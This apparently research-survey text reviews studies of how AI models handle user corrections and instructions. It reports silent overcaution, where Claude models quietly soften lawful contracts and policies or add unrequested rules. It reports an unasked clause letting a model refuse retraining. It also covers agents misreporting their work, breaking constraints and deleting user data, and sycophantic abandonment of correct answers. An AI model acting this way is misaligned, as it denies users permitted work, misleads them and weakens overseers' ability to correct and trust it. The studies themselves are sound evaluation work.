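- **Confidence.** Models that were surer of their first answer were no less likely to end up with the right one.
- **Familiarity.** Questions about well-known people and things, which a model has probably read more about, showed no consistent difference.
- **Complexity.** Problems that needed more reasoning steps produced little or no extra resistance.
- **Particular questions.** Different models got stuck on different questions, so a few especially difficult ones can't explain the pattern.

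Making the model's answers more varied in each round helped little by itself. Results improved when the researchers also generated 25 answers at a time and discarded any the model had already tried, but accuracy stayed below the target. They concluded that the mechanism remains unknown.

### Giving way to users who are wrong

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented a report on how AI models handle climate science. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), researchers in one experiment challenged models' correct answers, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise, and finally with made-up evidence. All 15 models gave way on some answers, and some could be pushed into endorsing false claims, such as that carbon dioxide isn't the main driver of climate change.

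Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure. About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first disagreement, before the user had offered any evidence. (This doesn't mean that models changed eight in ten of their answers.)

Leona Verdadero, the report's lead author at UNESCO, calls this a design flaw because models are "incentivised to agree with their user" (quoted in Kitson, 2026, *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*). That explanation is reasonable, but the pushback experiment as described doesn't test it, because it compares responses to pressure rather than models trained in different ways.

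Illingworth (2026) points out in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* that the report also gives no results for individual models in this experiment. He ran a small version with 27 conversations about three false claims, nine each with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. None of them changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini kept saying the claims were false, while the free version of ChatGPT stopped saying so in five of its nine conversations. Four of those five came when he claimed to be a climate scientist, which suggests that who makes the correction also matters. Three claims are too few to rank the products, but the results show that assistants don't always give way at once.

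Other recent tests also show large differences between models. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a student insists that a correct solution to an engineering problem is wrong, and the model has to decide whether to confirm the solution. GPT-6 Astra confirmed the correct work 96.5% of the time, Claude Fable 5.1 92.5% and Claude Opus 5 90.5%. On problems they had been able to solve themselves, the commercial models rejected the correct solution in 12.4% of cases overall. Gemini 4 Argon did so least often, at 1.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro most often, at 25.5%. A model that can solve a problem may therefore still reject a correct solution when a student objects to it, though the best current models usually don't.

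A model can also give way because it never knew the answer. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) first tests the model on each question without pressure, in the same language, to separate these cases from ones where the model abandons an answer it could get right. If the model answers wrongly before it yields, it also lacked the knowledge, and better resistance to pressure wouldn't have produced the right answer.

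### Which way preference training pushes

Pan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, explain why studies of stubbornness and sycophancy seem to contradict each other. In many tests of stubbornness, the assistant has written a long solution and the user replies with a short remark, so most of the information in the conversation supports the assistant's answer. In many tests of sycophancy, the user states an opinion and the assistant has contributed little or nothing. A model that simply relied on whichever side had supplied more information would look stubborn in the first kind of test and sycophantic in the second.

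They therefore designed conversations in which both sides supply the same amount. The user and the assistant take turns assigning colours to objects or numbers to letters, and they always disagree. The user might say that the cup is red and the assistant that it is blue. The user then asks what colour the cup is. Neither answer is more plausible, and each side has the last word equally often. The score is

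(answers matching the user − answers matching the assistant) / (answers matching either)

It runs from −1, where the model always sides with its own earlier statements, to +1, where it always sides with the user.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored highest of the 52 models tested, at about +0.8, which means they sided with the user in roughly nine cases out of ten. Most open models tuned as assistants also leaned strongly towards the user. Reasoning models and models without such tuning scored close to zero. The newer Claude 4 and GPT-5 families showed little or no lean.

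These comparisons can't isolate preference training, because developers combine several kinds of training and rarely publish all the details. To address this, Pan and colleagues further trained two small open assistants, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion. Training on either of two standard sets of preference comparisons, one from people and one from AI judges, made both models side with the user more, while training on any of three sets of worked reasoning made them do so less.

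In this experiment, more preference training gave the user's words more weight. This is direct evidence against the simplest account of preference training, in which an assistant learns to serve an idealised user and therefore stops listening to the real one. However, both models had already been tuned as assistants, so the experiment measures only the effect of additional training. The researchers also used DPO for the preference data and imitation for the reasoning data, so the difference between the two could come partly from the training method.

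The result fits more easily with the more specific prediction from voting theory, that an assistant will follow an instruction almost always or almost never, depending on what most raters preferred. Raters probably reward answers that accept what the user has just said about a cup. They may still prefer a full-page answer to a two-line one, but Pan and colleagues didn't test instructions about length or style.

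A score near zero also needs careful interpretation. The researchers read a sample of the reasoning from two reasoning models and found that the models mostly looked for the latest value, regardless of who had given it. Because each side speaks last equally often, a model that always follows this rule scores exactly zero, yet it accepts every correction that comes last. This rule is nearly ideal for preferences, since users are entitled to change their minds, but for facts it would mean accepting whichever claim came last.

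### Stubborn and compliant in the same conversation

One model can show both failures for reasons other than the balance of information. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. They measured a model's confidence in an answer without leaving it any memory of having given that answer, which is impossible with people. They found that the models favoured their own earlier choices, which raised their confidence and made them less likely to change their answers. But the models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them compared with advice that agreed.

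An ideal Bayesian reasoner wouldn't become more confident just because it had already answered, and it would weigh agreement and disagreement by how informative each was. In these models, having already answered makes a change of mind less likely and criticism makes it more likely, so a small change in the conversation can decide the outcome. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Jiang and colleagues' finding that confidence doesn't predict resistance. They compared questions on which a model was more or less sure at the start, whereas Kumaran and colleagues studied the effect of having already made a choice.

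Agreeing with a correction is also much easier than acting on it. In the sycophancy tests, a model only has to change its verdict, which takes a few words. In *Feedback Friction* it has to find a new solution, and in InterruptBench it has to undo what it has typed into a website. An assistant can therefore agree with a correction and still not act on it, and a test that scored only the first sentence of its reply would count this as compliance.

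The right response also differs between these tests. In InterruptBench, users correct the agent about their own preferences, so it should always follow them, while the students in *TrussTutor-Bench* are wrong about a fact. The feedback in Jiang's experiment also concerns facts, but it comes from a source that can see the answer. Because the studies also use different models, tasks and kinds of pressure, comparing their figures can't show whether a given model treats preferences and facts differently. A better test would give the same assistant both kinds of correction in equally firm words, such as a complaint that its answer was too long and a false claim that raw chicken keeps all day on the counter.

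In a single experiment on factual questions, *Room to Reconsider* (2026) measures how often a challenge makes a model abandon a correct answer and how often it makes the model correct a wrong one. The study cites earlier work in which adjusting a model's internal activity to control sycophancy also made the model less likely to agree with users who were right, and it finds a related effect on self-correction. Developers trying to reduce sycophancy would miss these effects if they measured only how often the model held firm.

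*Room to Reconsider* also finds that the balance depends on how much the model may write before it answers. With room to reason, even a challenge that contains no new information can prompt it to recheck its work and correct a mistake. It is more likely to simply agree with pushback when its reply has to be very short. A user who asks for two lines may therefore get an assistant that gives in more easily, unless it can reason before writing them.

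## Scripted tests of unwelcome instructions and of the user's style

Office requests can be more contentious than a request for directions from a different museum. A company may want a harsh contract or a strict staff policy, and an assistant trained to be careful may write something milder. AlShikh's study of silent overrides tested this with lawful, clear instructions. Other researchers have kept the request the same and varied the user's apparent schooling, fluency or language.

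### Drafts that come back softer

AlShikh gave each of 15 models the same 145 work orders from 12 areas of business and scheduled one answer to each order. The orders included writing a staff policy and updating an internal API, the interface through which a company's programs exchange data. A silent override meant that a model weakened or altered the instruction without flagging the change.

Claude Opus 5.5 did this on 62 of the 145 orders (42.8%) and Claude Fable 5.2 on 43 (29.7%). The combined rate for the other 13 models was 5.8%. Among those, Gemini 4 Neon had the highest rate at 13.8%, GPT-6.2 Sol reached 12.4%, and the remaining eleven averaged about 4.5%. Chance does not plausibly explain a gap this wide.

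The Claude figures may be a little low. They include every scheduled order, but 11 Opus runs and 25 Fable runs apparently produced no usable result. Leaving those out raises the rates to 46.3% for Opus and 35.8% for Fable.

AlShikh reports separate rates for the four areas where the gap was widest. The last row of the table follows from the totals.

| Area of business | Two Claude models | Other 13 models |
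|---|---|---|
| Legal | 70.8% | 19.9% |
| Human resources | 66.7% | 5.1% |
| Healthcare operations | 65.4% | 5.9% |
| Financial and wealth management | 65.4% | 6.5% |
| The other eight areas together | about 20% | about 4% |

Each Claude figure in the first four rows is based on about 25 drafts, since there were roughly a dozen orders per area. The Claude models also had about five times the others' rate in the remaining eight areas, so the difference isn't limited to the four where a bad document can harm somebody's job, savings or health. Caution is a natural explanation for the difference in those four.

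### The author, the prompts and the grading

The study's author is almost certainly the Waseem AlShikh whom MIT Technology Review lists as chief technology officer and co-founder of Writer. Writer sells AI agents to large companies and runs them on its own language models, so it competes with Anthropic for the kind of work in the test. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but it makes it important to know who wrote the orders and who graded the drafts, and the study's abstract identifies neither.

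An overly strict grader would probably have raised every model's rate, so strictness alone is a poor explanation for the gap between Claude and the other models. The choice of orders is a bigger worry, because if somebody had noticed Claude softening certain documents and built the test around similar ones, Claude would look worse than it would on a fair sample of office work. An independent team could settle this by writing new orders without first trying them on any model.

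Some softened clauses may also be fair readings of the request. Suppose two companies have agreed that either can end a contract without notice. Adding "except where the law requires notice" changes very little, since the law would apply anyway, but requiring 30 days' notice changes the deal. A grader who looked only for added qualifications would count both as overrides.

This objection is strongest for the legal orders. The other 13 models silently changed nearly 20% of them, compared with about 4.5% of the remaining instructions, and models have presumably learned from many contracts with such qualifications. The objection is much weaker for human resources, where the Claude models altered two in three instructions and the other models altered one in twenty.

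Ordinary carelessness is another possible explanation, since models often break business instructions. *The Instruction Gap* (Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed, 2026) tested 13 models and settings at the software company Yellow.ai on 600 workplace queries, with rules about scope, format, tone and procedure. Even the best, GPT-5, broke the rules 660 times, more than once per query on average, and the worst broke them 1,330 times. Claude Sonnet 4 came third with 731 violations, though it also did the grading. All these models are now old, but nothing in the results suggests that Claude models are unusually bad at following business rules.

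*MultiVerse*, the test of delegated tasks, offers a more recent comparison. Averaged across models, it found the most violations in instructions about what to say and how to format it, when to ask for clarification, and which procedures to follow. Three of the four most compliant models were GPT models, so some of the gap in AlShikh's results might reflect a general difference in obedience that is not specific to unwelcome instructions.

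The direction of the changes would help distinguish carelessness from caution. A careless model should sometimes make a contract harsher than the user asked, while a cautious one should nearly always make it milder. AlShikh's headline rate combines weakened instructions with instructions altered in other ways, so it can't show what share of the changes went in each direction.

### Admitting it afterwards

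AlShikh also challenged Claude about 65 of its overrides in four-turn exchanges. In 75.4% of cases, Claude explicitly admitted that it had substituted its own judgement for the user's. In another 20.0%, it deflected, denied the edit or kept its caveats.

An admission suggests overriding rather than ignoring, but Claude could also admit to it out of sycophancy. To tell which, a researcher would have to make the same accusation about drafts that Claude had not altered. If Claude admitted to altering those too, the 75.4% would mostly measure sycophancy.

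A model may also have no record of why it made a change. In *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (2026), Lundqvist describes using Opus 5.5 to write training documents for another model. He wanted the documents to make it believable that a model would accept correction even in extreme cases, but Opus added a clause saying that a model may decline to carry out a change it finds abhorrent. The model trained on the documents never consented to objectionable retraining, however much of the material it had seen. When Lundqvist pressed Opus for an explanation, it acknowledged that he hadn't asked for the clause, said that its notes gave no reason for it, and offered a guess.

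This is a single anecdote about an unusual task, but it shows the harm a silent change can do. Lundqvist ran an entire experiment before he discovered that one of its main components was wrong. The explanation he eventually got was a reconstruction from the transcript, much like one an outside reader might have written.

### Where the silence might come from

AlShikh compared finished products, so the study can't show what in Anthropic's training produced the difference, or whether preference training contributed. The closest evidence on training itself comes from Zahraei and colleagues, who used paired documents to measure how much less often a model summarized a document faithfully when it disagreed with the main claim.

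They ran this test on open models whose developers had released copies from different stages of training. The table gives the gap in percentage points, first after the model learned to imitate written answers and then after preference training with DPO.

| Model | After imitation | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3, 8 billion parameters | 6.3 | 26.1 |
| Tulu-3, 70 billion parameters | 4.2 | 31.2 |
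| OLMo-3, 7 billion parameters | 5.0 | 11.3 |

Preference training also made the changes harder to notice. On documents that contained misinformation or social bias, the larger Tulu-3 model gave faithful summaries 90.9% of the time before preference training and 36.3% afterwards. The share of summaries that reversed the claim without any signal rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. Visible hedging, such as changing "confirmed" to "claims", rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

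Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the comparisons used in training taught the model to do this. If raters or judge models reject a faithful summary of a harmful claim and prefer one that leaves the claim out, the model learns that it will be penalized for repeating the claim but not for misreporting the document. However, the gap also grew in a training run without safety data, where imitation produced a gap of 8.7 points and preference training added another 11.5. Safety examples therefore can't be the only cause.

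This is good evidence that preference training can produce silent changes, but it comes from open models summarizing documents. The Claude model in the same study behaved differently from the Claude models in AlShikh's. On the misinformation and bias documents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the claim only 1.3% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 was similarly transparent in *DeflectBench* (2026), a test in which users ask for rhetorical fallacies, such as answering a criticism by pointing to someone else's faults. It refused 47.3% of the time, labelled its answer as a fallacy 51.2% of the time, and almost never wrote one without comment.

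Newer Claude models objected silently to a contract, whereas older ones objected openly to misinformation. One possible reason is that misinformation is an obvious thing to refuse and payment terms are not, so the model complies but softens the wording. Developers could easily miss this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model rarely over-refused benign requests, but a test that counts refusals would treat a quietly softened contract as a success.

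Anthropic has offered its own explanation for similar complaints from users. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that in November the founder of a dating company accused Claude of silently adding rules to ignore users' skin-tone preferences. He said the agent seemed to agree to a policy on race, then removed it without reporting the change. Many people objected to the product itself, but an open refusal would have dealt with that.

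Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, said that nobody had trained Claude to sabotage work. He attributed some of the reports to "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too closely to rules it has made for itself during long tasks. That may be right about the dating company, but it is a less convincing explanation for AlShikh's results, since a model drafting a single policy has had little time to accumulate such rules.

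Developers have also concealed limits on purpose. Pearl recalls that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June with safeguards that made it less effective at certain tasks without any notice to the user. After AI researchers protested, the company said it had made the wrong tradeoff. A user who receives a weakened answer can't tell whether it comes from a deliberate safeguard, a learned habit or a mistake.

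### Corrections from someone who seems educated

All the orders in AlShikh's test came from a business user whose authority was clear. An assistant may respond differently to the same words if it has a different impression of the writer. The forum post *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you’re educated* reports an experiment on whether such impressions change how a model responds to corrections of fact.

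The post builds on 2024 work by Chen and colleagues, who studied Llama's estimates of the user's age, education and income. Simple detectors can read these estimates from the numbers that make up the model's internal activity, even though the estimates aren't visible in the text. In a technique called steering, researchers add a fixed pattern to those numbers to make the model act as if the user had a college education, or subtract it to make the model act as if the user had little schooling.

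The post tested Llama-2-13b-chat, a 2023 model, on school arithmetic problems. In one, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18. After the model answered correctly, the user said he was quite sure the answer was 22 and asked the model to check again. A follow-up swapped the numbers, so that the model had answered 22 and the user correctly insisted on 18.

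| Steering | Accepted a wrong correction | Accepted a valid correction | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 86% | 24 |
| Towards "educated" | 97% | 99.5% | 2.5 |
| Towards "uneducated" | 39% | 64% | 25 |

An equally strong push in a random direction changed nothing, and the model still accepted 85% of valid corrections. The results therefore depend on the direction of the push, not just on disturbing the model.

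The model rejected valid corrections 36% of the time when it took the user to be uneducated, but only once in 200 attempts when it took the user to be educated. It also served users it took to be educated badly, because it accepted nearly all their corrections, valid or not. The last column shows how well the model distinguished valid corrections from invalid ones. It did this about equally well without steering and when it took the user to be uneducated, but hardly at all when it took the user to be educated.

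In the theory's terms, the model treated schooling as a sign of a high β and gave the user's words more weight. One commenter thought this reasonable, since a coding assistant ought to defer more to a skilled programmer than to a novice. The author agreed that a user's competence could affect how readily a model rechecks its work. But the user gave no argument, and the model could have checked the arithmetic, after which it would not have mattered who questioned it. The model's concessions were also shortest in the condition where it conceded most often.

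Steering also has limits as a stand-in for real users. The author chose the steering strength, and an ordinary user's vocabulary may shift the model's guess much less. The pattern for education may also encode related traits, such as confidence or formality. In the follow-up, the author supplied the wrong answer, and the model may have abandoned it more easily than an answer it had worked out itself.

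The post covers one old model and one kind of problem, and another commenter noted that current assistants often recheck their work when challenged. Illingworth's small test is slight evidence that the effect survives in newer products, since the free version of ChatGPT gave way mostly when he claimed to be a climate scientist. However, he stated his expertise openly, whereas the steered Llama had only an internal estimate of the user's expertise.

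### Habit, judgement or misunderstanding

When an assistant serves some users worse than others, it may be following a learned default that suits other people. Such a default should affect everyone who makes the same request, and stating an exception should weaken it. The assistant may instead have judged who is asking, in which case its answers should change when only the description of the user changes. Or it may have understood less of what the user wrote, in which case the quality of its answers should vary with wording and language, even for the same person.

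The steering experiment kept every word of the conversation the same, so it tests for a judgement about the user. An older study by Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) also tested for this, by putting a short biography of the user before test questions. Models answered less accurately when the biography described someone with less schooling or weaker English. The questions were identical, so the models can't have had more trouble reading them.

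Models don't always act on what they can infer about a user. *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?* (2026) examined how models choose a language for people who mix two, such as Korean and English. One model, EXAONE, picked up rough cues about the user's first language, but these only slightly affected its choice. EXAONE and another model, Qwen, responded in nearly the same way whether users had limited, working or native ability in their second language. A beginner would probably have preferred an answer in a language they could read comfortably. Here the models adapted too little, and knowing more about the user would have helped.

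Real users reveal themselves through their writing, which makes the causes harder to separate. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) varied the fluency of real requests for writing help, producing 190,911 versions, and tested 34 open models. The least fluent requests got substantially worse answers than the most fluent ones.

The models didn't copy users' spelling mistakes, but they did mirror the vocabulary and rhetorical quality of the request. This suggests that misreading isn't the whole problem, since it wouldn't explain why the models reproduced the style of poor English while correcting its spelling. Matching the user's style may be a learned default. It is often pleasant in conversation, but unhelpful to someone who asks for help with a letter because their English is limited.

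The results for dialect are even more ambiguous. The shopping agent that Seshadri and colleagues tested did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English, but those participants wrote their own messages, so the comparison can't show whether the agent was judging the speakers or having trouble with the dialect.

There is better evidence of unequal understanding between whole languages. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) tested three leading models on reading questions in 12 languages. The models were less accurate than people in a variety of languages. English wasn't the strongest language for any of them, contrary to the common assumption that models do best in English and worse in languages less like it.

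The quality of answers also varies with the language of the question. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) collected ten answers to each question in each language from several models and had an AI judge score them. Answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew consistently scored lower than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. The researchers translated some answers between English and Hindi, in both directions, to check whether the judge was biased against Hindi. Answers first written in English still scored better after translation into Hindi than Hindi answers did after translation into English, so the Hindi answers themselves were worse, regardless of the language the judge read them in.

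### The same instruction in four languages

A model can understand an instruction in one language and fail to follow its translation. Mason (2026), in *Imperative Interference*, studied this with the standing instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He divided them into 56 blocks, had Gemini translate them into Mandarin, French and Spanish, and wrote 22 English test messages to see whether models followed particular instructions. The translated instructions were the kind an operator gives, so the experiment is only indirect evidence of how models treat users who write in other languages.

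The scores below run from 0, where the model followed none of the instructions, to 1, where it followed all of them.

| Model | English | Mandarin | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Some individual instructions showed much larger differences than the averages do. One was not to use the to-do list while saving changes to code. Haiku followed it every time in English and never in Mandarin, while Gemini did the reverse. Another was to hand complex searches to a tool called Explore. The Spanish translation turned the tool's name into the ordinary verb "explorar", and Haiku's score dropped from 1.00 to 0.22. Haiku seems to have simply misunderstood the instruction because of the translation.

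Mason also argues for a social cause. A command such as "NEVER do X" exercises authority, he says, and its force differs between languages, whereas "X: disabled" states a fact. When he rewrote the instruction about the to-do list to state what was disabled and what was required, the variation in scores between languages fell by 81%, and Haiku's score in Mandarin rose from 0 to 1, but Gemini's results didn't improve.

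He then removed instructions to see how they affected one another. In English, each removal made Haiku follow the whole set less well. In Spanish, most removals made it follow the rest slightly better, as if the instructions had been interfering with one another. After he rewrote three Spanish commands as statements, removing instructions generally reduced compliance again, and the effects of some instructions he hadn't rewritten also changed.

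The practical result is more convincing than the explanation, because the rewriting changed more than the tone. The original to-do instruction was conditional, roughly "when doing this, don't do that", and the new version was a plain list that didn't depend on context. When Mason sorted all 22 instructions by style, the conditional ones varied 2.9 times as much between languages as the direct ones. But his examples of the direct style, "Do X" and "Don't do X", are commands. If plain commands work fairly consistently across languages, the problem may be complicated sentences rather than authority.

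The evidence is also thin. Each test ran three times, no native speaker checked the translations, and the work on how instructions interact used only Haiku. Removing instructions in Spanish had an average effect of +0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely distinguishable from no effect. Some models graded their own answers, in 7 of the 22 tests according to one passage and in 18 according to another.

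*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), a study of the instruction files that programmers write for coding agents, recommends commands, which is the opposite of Mason's advice about tone. It largely agrees with Mason about structure, advising programmers to state one concrete behaviour per rule and avoid vague conditions such as "when appropriate". This agreement also suggests that clarity is a better explanation than authority.

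### A default that one sentence reverses

Outdated instruction files provide clearer evidence of a learned default. Programmers often change their code and forget to update the file, so it still describes the old code. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) found that agents tend to follow the outdated file even when the current code contradicts it. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, did so in 93.9% of its choices.

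The researchers then added one sentence stating which source took precedence, leaving the stale file's wording and position unchanged. The agents' choices now followed the added sentence, and the share of Codex runs that passed the software's tests rose from 78.8% to 100%. The user and the language had not changed, and the agents could evidently read both the file and the code. They had been treating a written instruction as the higher authority until the added sentence told them otherwise.

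Some learned habits are harder to change. Zahraei and colleagues also tried prompts designed to keep summaries faithful, but they didn't remove the gap between claims the models agreed with and claims they didn't. AlShikh's work orders were already explicit, yet Opus 5.5 changed more than two in five of them without saying so.

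## Logs of real use

Logs of real use show what people ask for and complain about, including things no test designer would have thought of, whereas a scripted test checks only the instructions its researcher chose. Failures in the logs aren't labeled, so most researchers look for *pushback*, meaning a user's visible correction, rejection or complaint. They usually search with a language model, because no team could read hundreds of thousands of conversations. The most detailed studies cover programmers, some of whom publish their sessions with AI agents alongside their code.

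### Finding failures in 20,574 coding sessions

Tang and colleagues collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public software projects, from September 2024 to April 2026. In about 12,200 sessions, the developer worked with an agent inside a code editor. In the rest, the developer used the command line, which people tend to use for larger jobs with less supervision.

The researchers counted something as a failure only if the developer objected to it in the conversation. This rule is sensible for matters of preference, since an agent's choice that looks odd to an outsider may suit the developer. But it misses cases where a developer undid a change without mentioning it.

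GPT-5.4 processed each session as a whole, because an objection in the eighth message may refer to an instruction in the third. It flagged 29,896 possible episodes of failure, each with quotations as evidence. The researchers read 100 of these and found two common kinds of false alarm. GPT-5.4 sometimes flagged an agent for falling short of good practice when the developer hadn't complained, or for never doing a job when the log wouldn't have shown whether it had.

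They therefore had GPT-5.4 check every claim against its quotations in a second pass, which kept 16,118 episodes, or 53.9%. Two people then reviewed 200 of these and accepted 93% as genuine. About 5,800 of the rejected episodes were of the first kind, where the model had applied its own standard for a good agent instead of the developer's. Without the second pass, they would have measured how far agents depart from an idealised user.

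The table gives the share of episodes that involved each type of failure. The columns add up to more than 100% because one episode can involve several.

| What the agent did | All episodes | In an editor | At the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
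| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Ran a command incorrectly | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

These percentages are shares of the recorded failures, not of sessions. Some of the broken constraints in the first row (38%) concerned working style, such as a request to stop asking for confirmation or to mark tasks as done only after the developer had approved them. Others concerned scope. One developer wanted a minimal database change to let one column be empty, and the agent expanded it into a full migration procedure.

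In about 1,000 episodes, just over a quarter of those where an agent misreported its work, the agent had also broken a constraint. Typically, it reported that it had met the developer's condition when the conversation showed that it hadn't. Such a report has the same effect on the developer as a silent override, although the agent may only have failed to check.

Most failures only wasted the developer's time and reduced their trust. In 8.44% of episodes the agent did damage that was easy to reverse, and in 11 episodes the damage was hard to reverse. In one of those 11, a developer wanted to let users log in without passwords. The agent changed the settings of the user account database, which made the system delete and recreate it, destroying existing users' data. After the developer complained furiously, the agent prepared another change that would have deleted the accounts again. The developer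 had to point this out before the agent wrote that it needed to stop touching that configuration entirely.

Only 9.33% of episodes reached a visible resolution. Of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back in 91.49%, the developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%. The low resolution rate does not by itself show that most problems went unfixed, because developers rarely report that a fix worked and usually move on to the next task. The method also partly explains the 91.49%, because episodes are recorded only when a developer objects, which leaves out mistakes the agent notices first.

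### Default-driven override

Tang and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 assign a cause to each episode. The cause closest to overriding is default-driven override, in which an agent follows its habits instead of a preference the developer has stated. Their instructions to GPT-5.4 distinguish this from forgetting or misunderstanding the preference.

The label accounts for 4.91% of the causes assigned to broken constraints, not of all failures. It applies to about 390 of the 16,118 episodes (2.44%).

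The examples include agents that padded a minimal script or refused to call an available AI model. Another agent declined to take a screenshot because it wrongly assumed by default that it couldn't, even though it had access to Playwright, a tool that controls a web browser.

The label fits another example only loosely. A developer asked in Japanese for the latest code to go live. Out of habit, the agent joined two commands with "&&", which works in Bash, a widely used command line, but not in the version of PowerShell on the developer's computer. When the developer passed on the error message, the agent replied that it would run the commands separately. GPT-5.4 labelled this a default-driven override, but the developer had expressed no preference about how to join commands, so the agent had nothing to override.

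The 2.44% may therefore include episodes that don't belong. It probably also misses many that do, because GPT-5.4 attributed 36.49% of all episodes to a plain failure to follow instructions, a category for cases where the log showed no more specific reason. An agent that turned a small database change into a migration may well have been following a habit, but a log is rarely enough to prove that. In another 26.85% of episodes, GPT-5.4 couldn't determine any cause.

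In the quality checks, two researchers labelled 100 episodes by hand and agreed on the cause 65% of the time. GPT-5.4 matched their final labels 72% of the time. But a sample of 100 would be expected to contain only two or three default-driven overrides, far too few to show how accurately GPT-5.4 recognises them. Agents may override developers more or less often than the figure suggests.

Defaults also matter when a developer leaves something open. In one session, the developer asked, "could we paginate?" The agent built a page that keeps loading more items as the reader scrolls. The developer then asked how to get to the next page, and the agent explained that there was no need to navigate manually. Continuous scrolling was a reasonable guess about an ambiguous request, but the agent mistook a sign that the guess was wrong for a question about how to use the page. Of the episodes in which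 agents misread the developer, Tang and colleagues attribute 44.10% to gaps in the original request.

### Fewer failures, but a larger share of broken constraints

Failures per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. The fitted trend is a drop of about 0.1 failures per message over a year, which is large compared with the averages of 0.13 in editors and 0.05 at the command line. Better agents may explain the fall, but command-line sessions, which have fewer failures per message, also became more common during this period.

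Meanwhile, broken constraints made up a growing share of the remaining failures, which indicates that agents improved more slowly at keeping to constraints than at writing correct code. This share can grow even when agents break constraints less often. If failures per message halve while the share of broken constraints rises from 30% to 45%, broken constraints per message fall by a quarter.

The trend holds separately for editors and for the command line, so a shift in use between them can't explain it. Misreporting's share also rose overall, but the evidence for that trend is weaker. The rise isn't significant in either setting alone, and misreporting is more common at the command line, so the overall rise may largely reflect greater use of the command line.

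Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards what is easy to measure. Automatic tests can check whether code runs, but they don't check whether the agent left a file alone as the developer had asked. If they are right, agents neglect stated preferences partly because the tests leave those preferences out, in addition to anything agents learn from raters. Alternatively, developers may have given more instructions as they came to rely on agents, which would leave more constraints to break. The logs aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

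### Interruptions, pushback and surviving code

Some of Tang's data came from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an existing collection of sessions from developers who use Entire.io. This tool records work with coding agents and links each session to the code that the developer finally saved. The first release of *SWE-chat* contained 6,000 sessions. By September 2026 it had grown to almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects, with over 229,000 user messages.

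Tang and colleagues used 5,785 of these sessions, which made up more than a quarter of their total and about 70% of their command-line sessions. The two studies are therefore not independent, and any agreement between them about command-line agents is weaker evidence than it seems.

Baumann and colleagues measured how often users pushed back in sessions with Claude Code. They counted a user's message and the agent's response to it as one turn. Users interrupted Claude Code's work in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after it had finished in another 45.7%. Claude Code stopped to ask the user a question in about 3% of turns.

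This is roughly nine times the rate of failures per message that Tang and colleagues counted at the command line, mostly because the two studies count different things. Baumann and colleagues count any message that corrects the agent, rejects its work or reports a fault, and their corrections include supplying missing information or pointing out a better method. Tang and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to record only problems that had materially held the developer up, and then discarded nearly half of what it recorded. So the 45.7% measures how often people steer an agent, and much of that steering is ordinary collaboration.

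In one interrupted session, the user asked Claude Code to update a project's README, the file that introduces it to readers. The agent started running installation commands instead, so the user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. Users also often interrupted just as the agent finished a plan and was about to carry it out. The action that ends the planning stage was the last one in 14.7% of interrupted turns, though it makes up only 0.1% of all the agents' actions. These users apparently read the plan and objected before it could affect their code.

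Baumann and colleagues also had a language model classify users by how they behaved over a whole session. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal and repeatedly corrects how the agent pursues it. Users who changed the goal itself were much rarer, accounting for 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of the others. Scripted interruptions that change the task partway through therefore reflect something real developers do, but developers more often want the same task done differently.

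User corrections don't always work. In one session that the model rated 10 out of 100 for success, the agent kept changing the wrong setting of an animation despite them, and never checked whether it was changing the right one.

Another measure, which doesn't depend on what users write, is how much of the agents' code developers keep. Of the lines of code that agents produced, 59.4% remained in the code that developers saved. Developers decided not to keep most of the rest. The researchers checked 100 deletions by hand to see whether developers were merely moving or rewriting the lines, and in 92 of them nothing similar reappeared.

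In the April release, only 44.3% of agents' code had survived. The agents may have improved, but the sample also changed. The number of projects more than tripled, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

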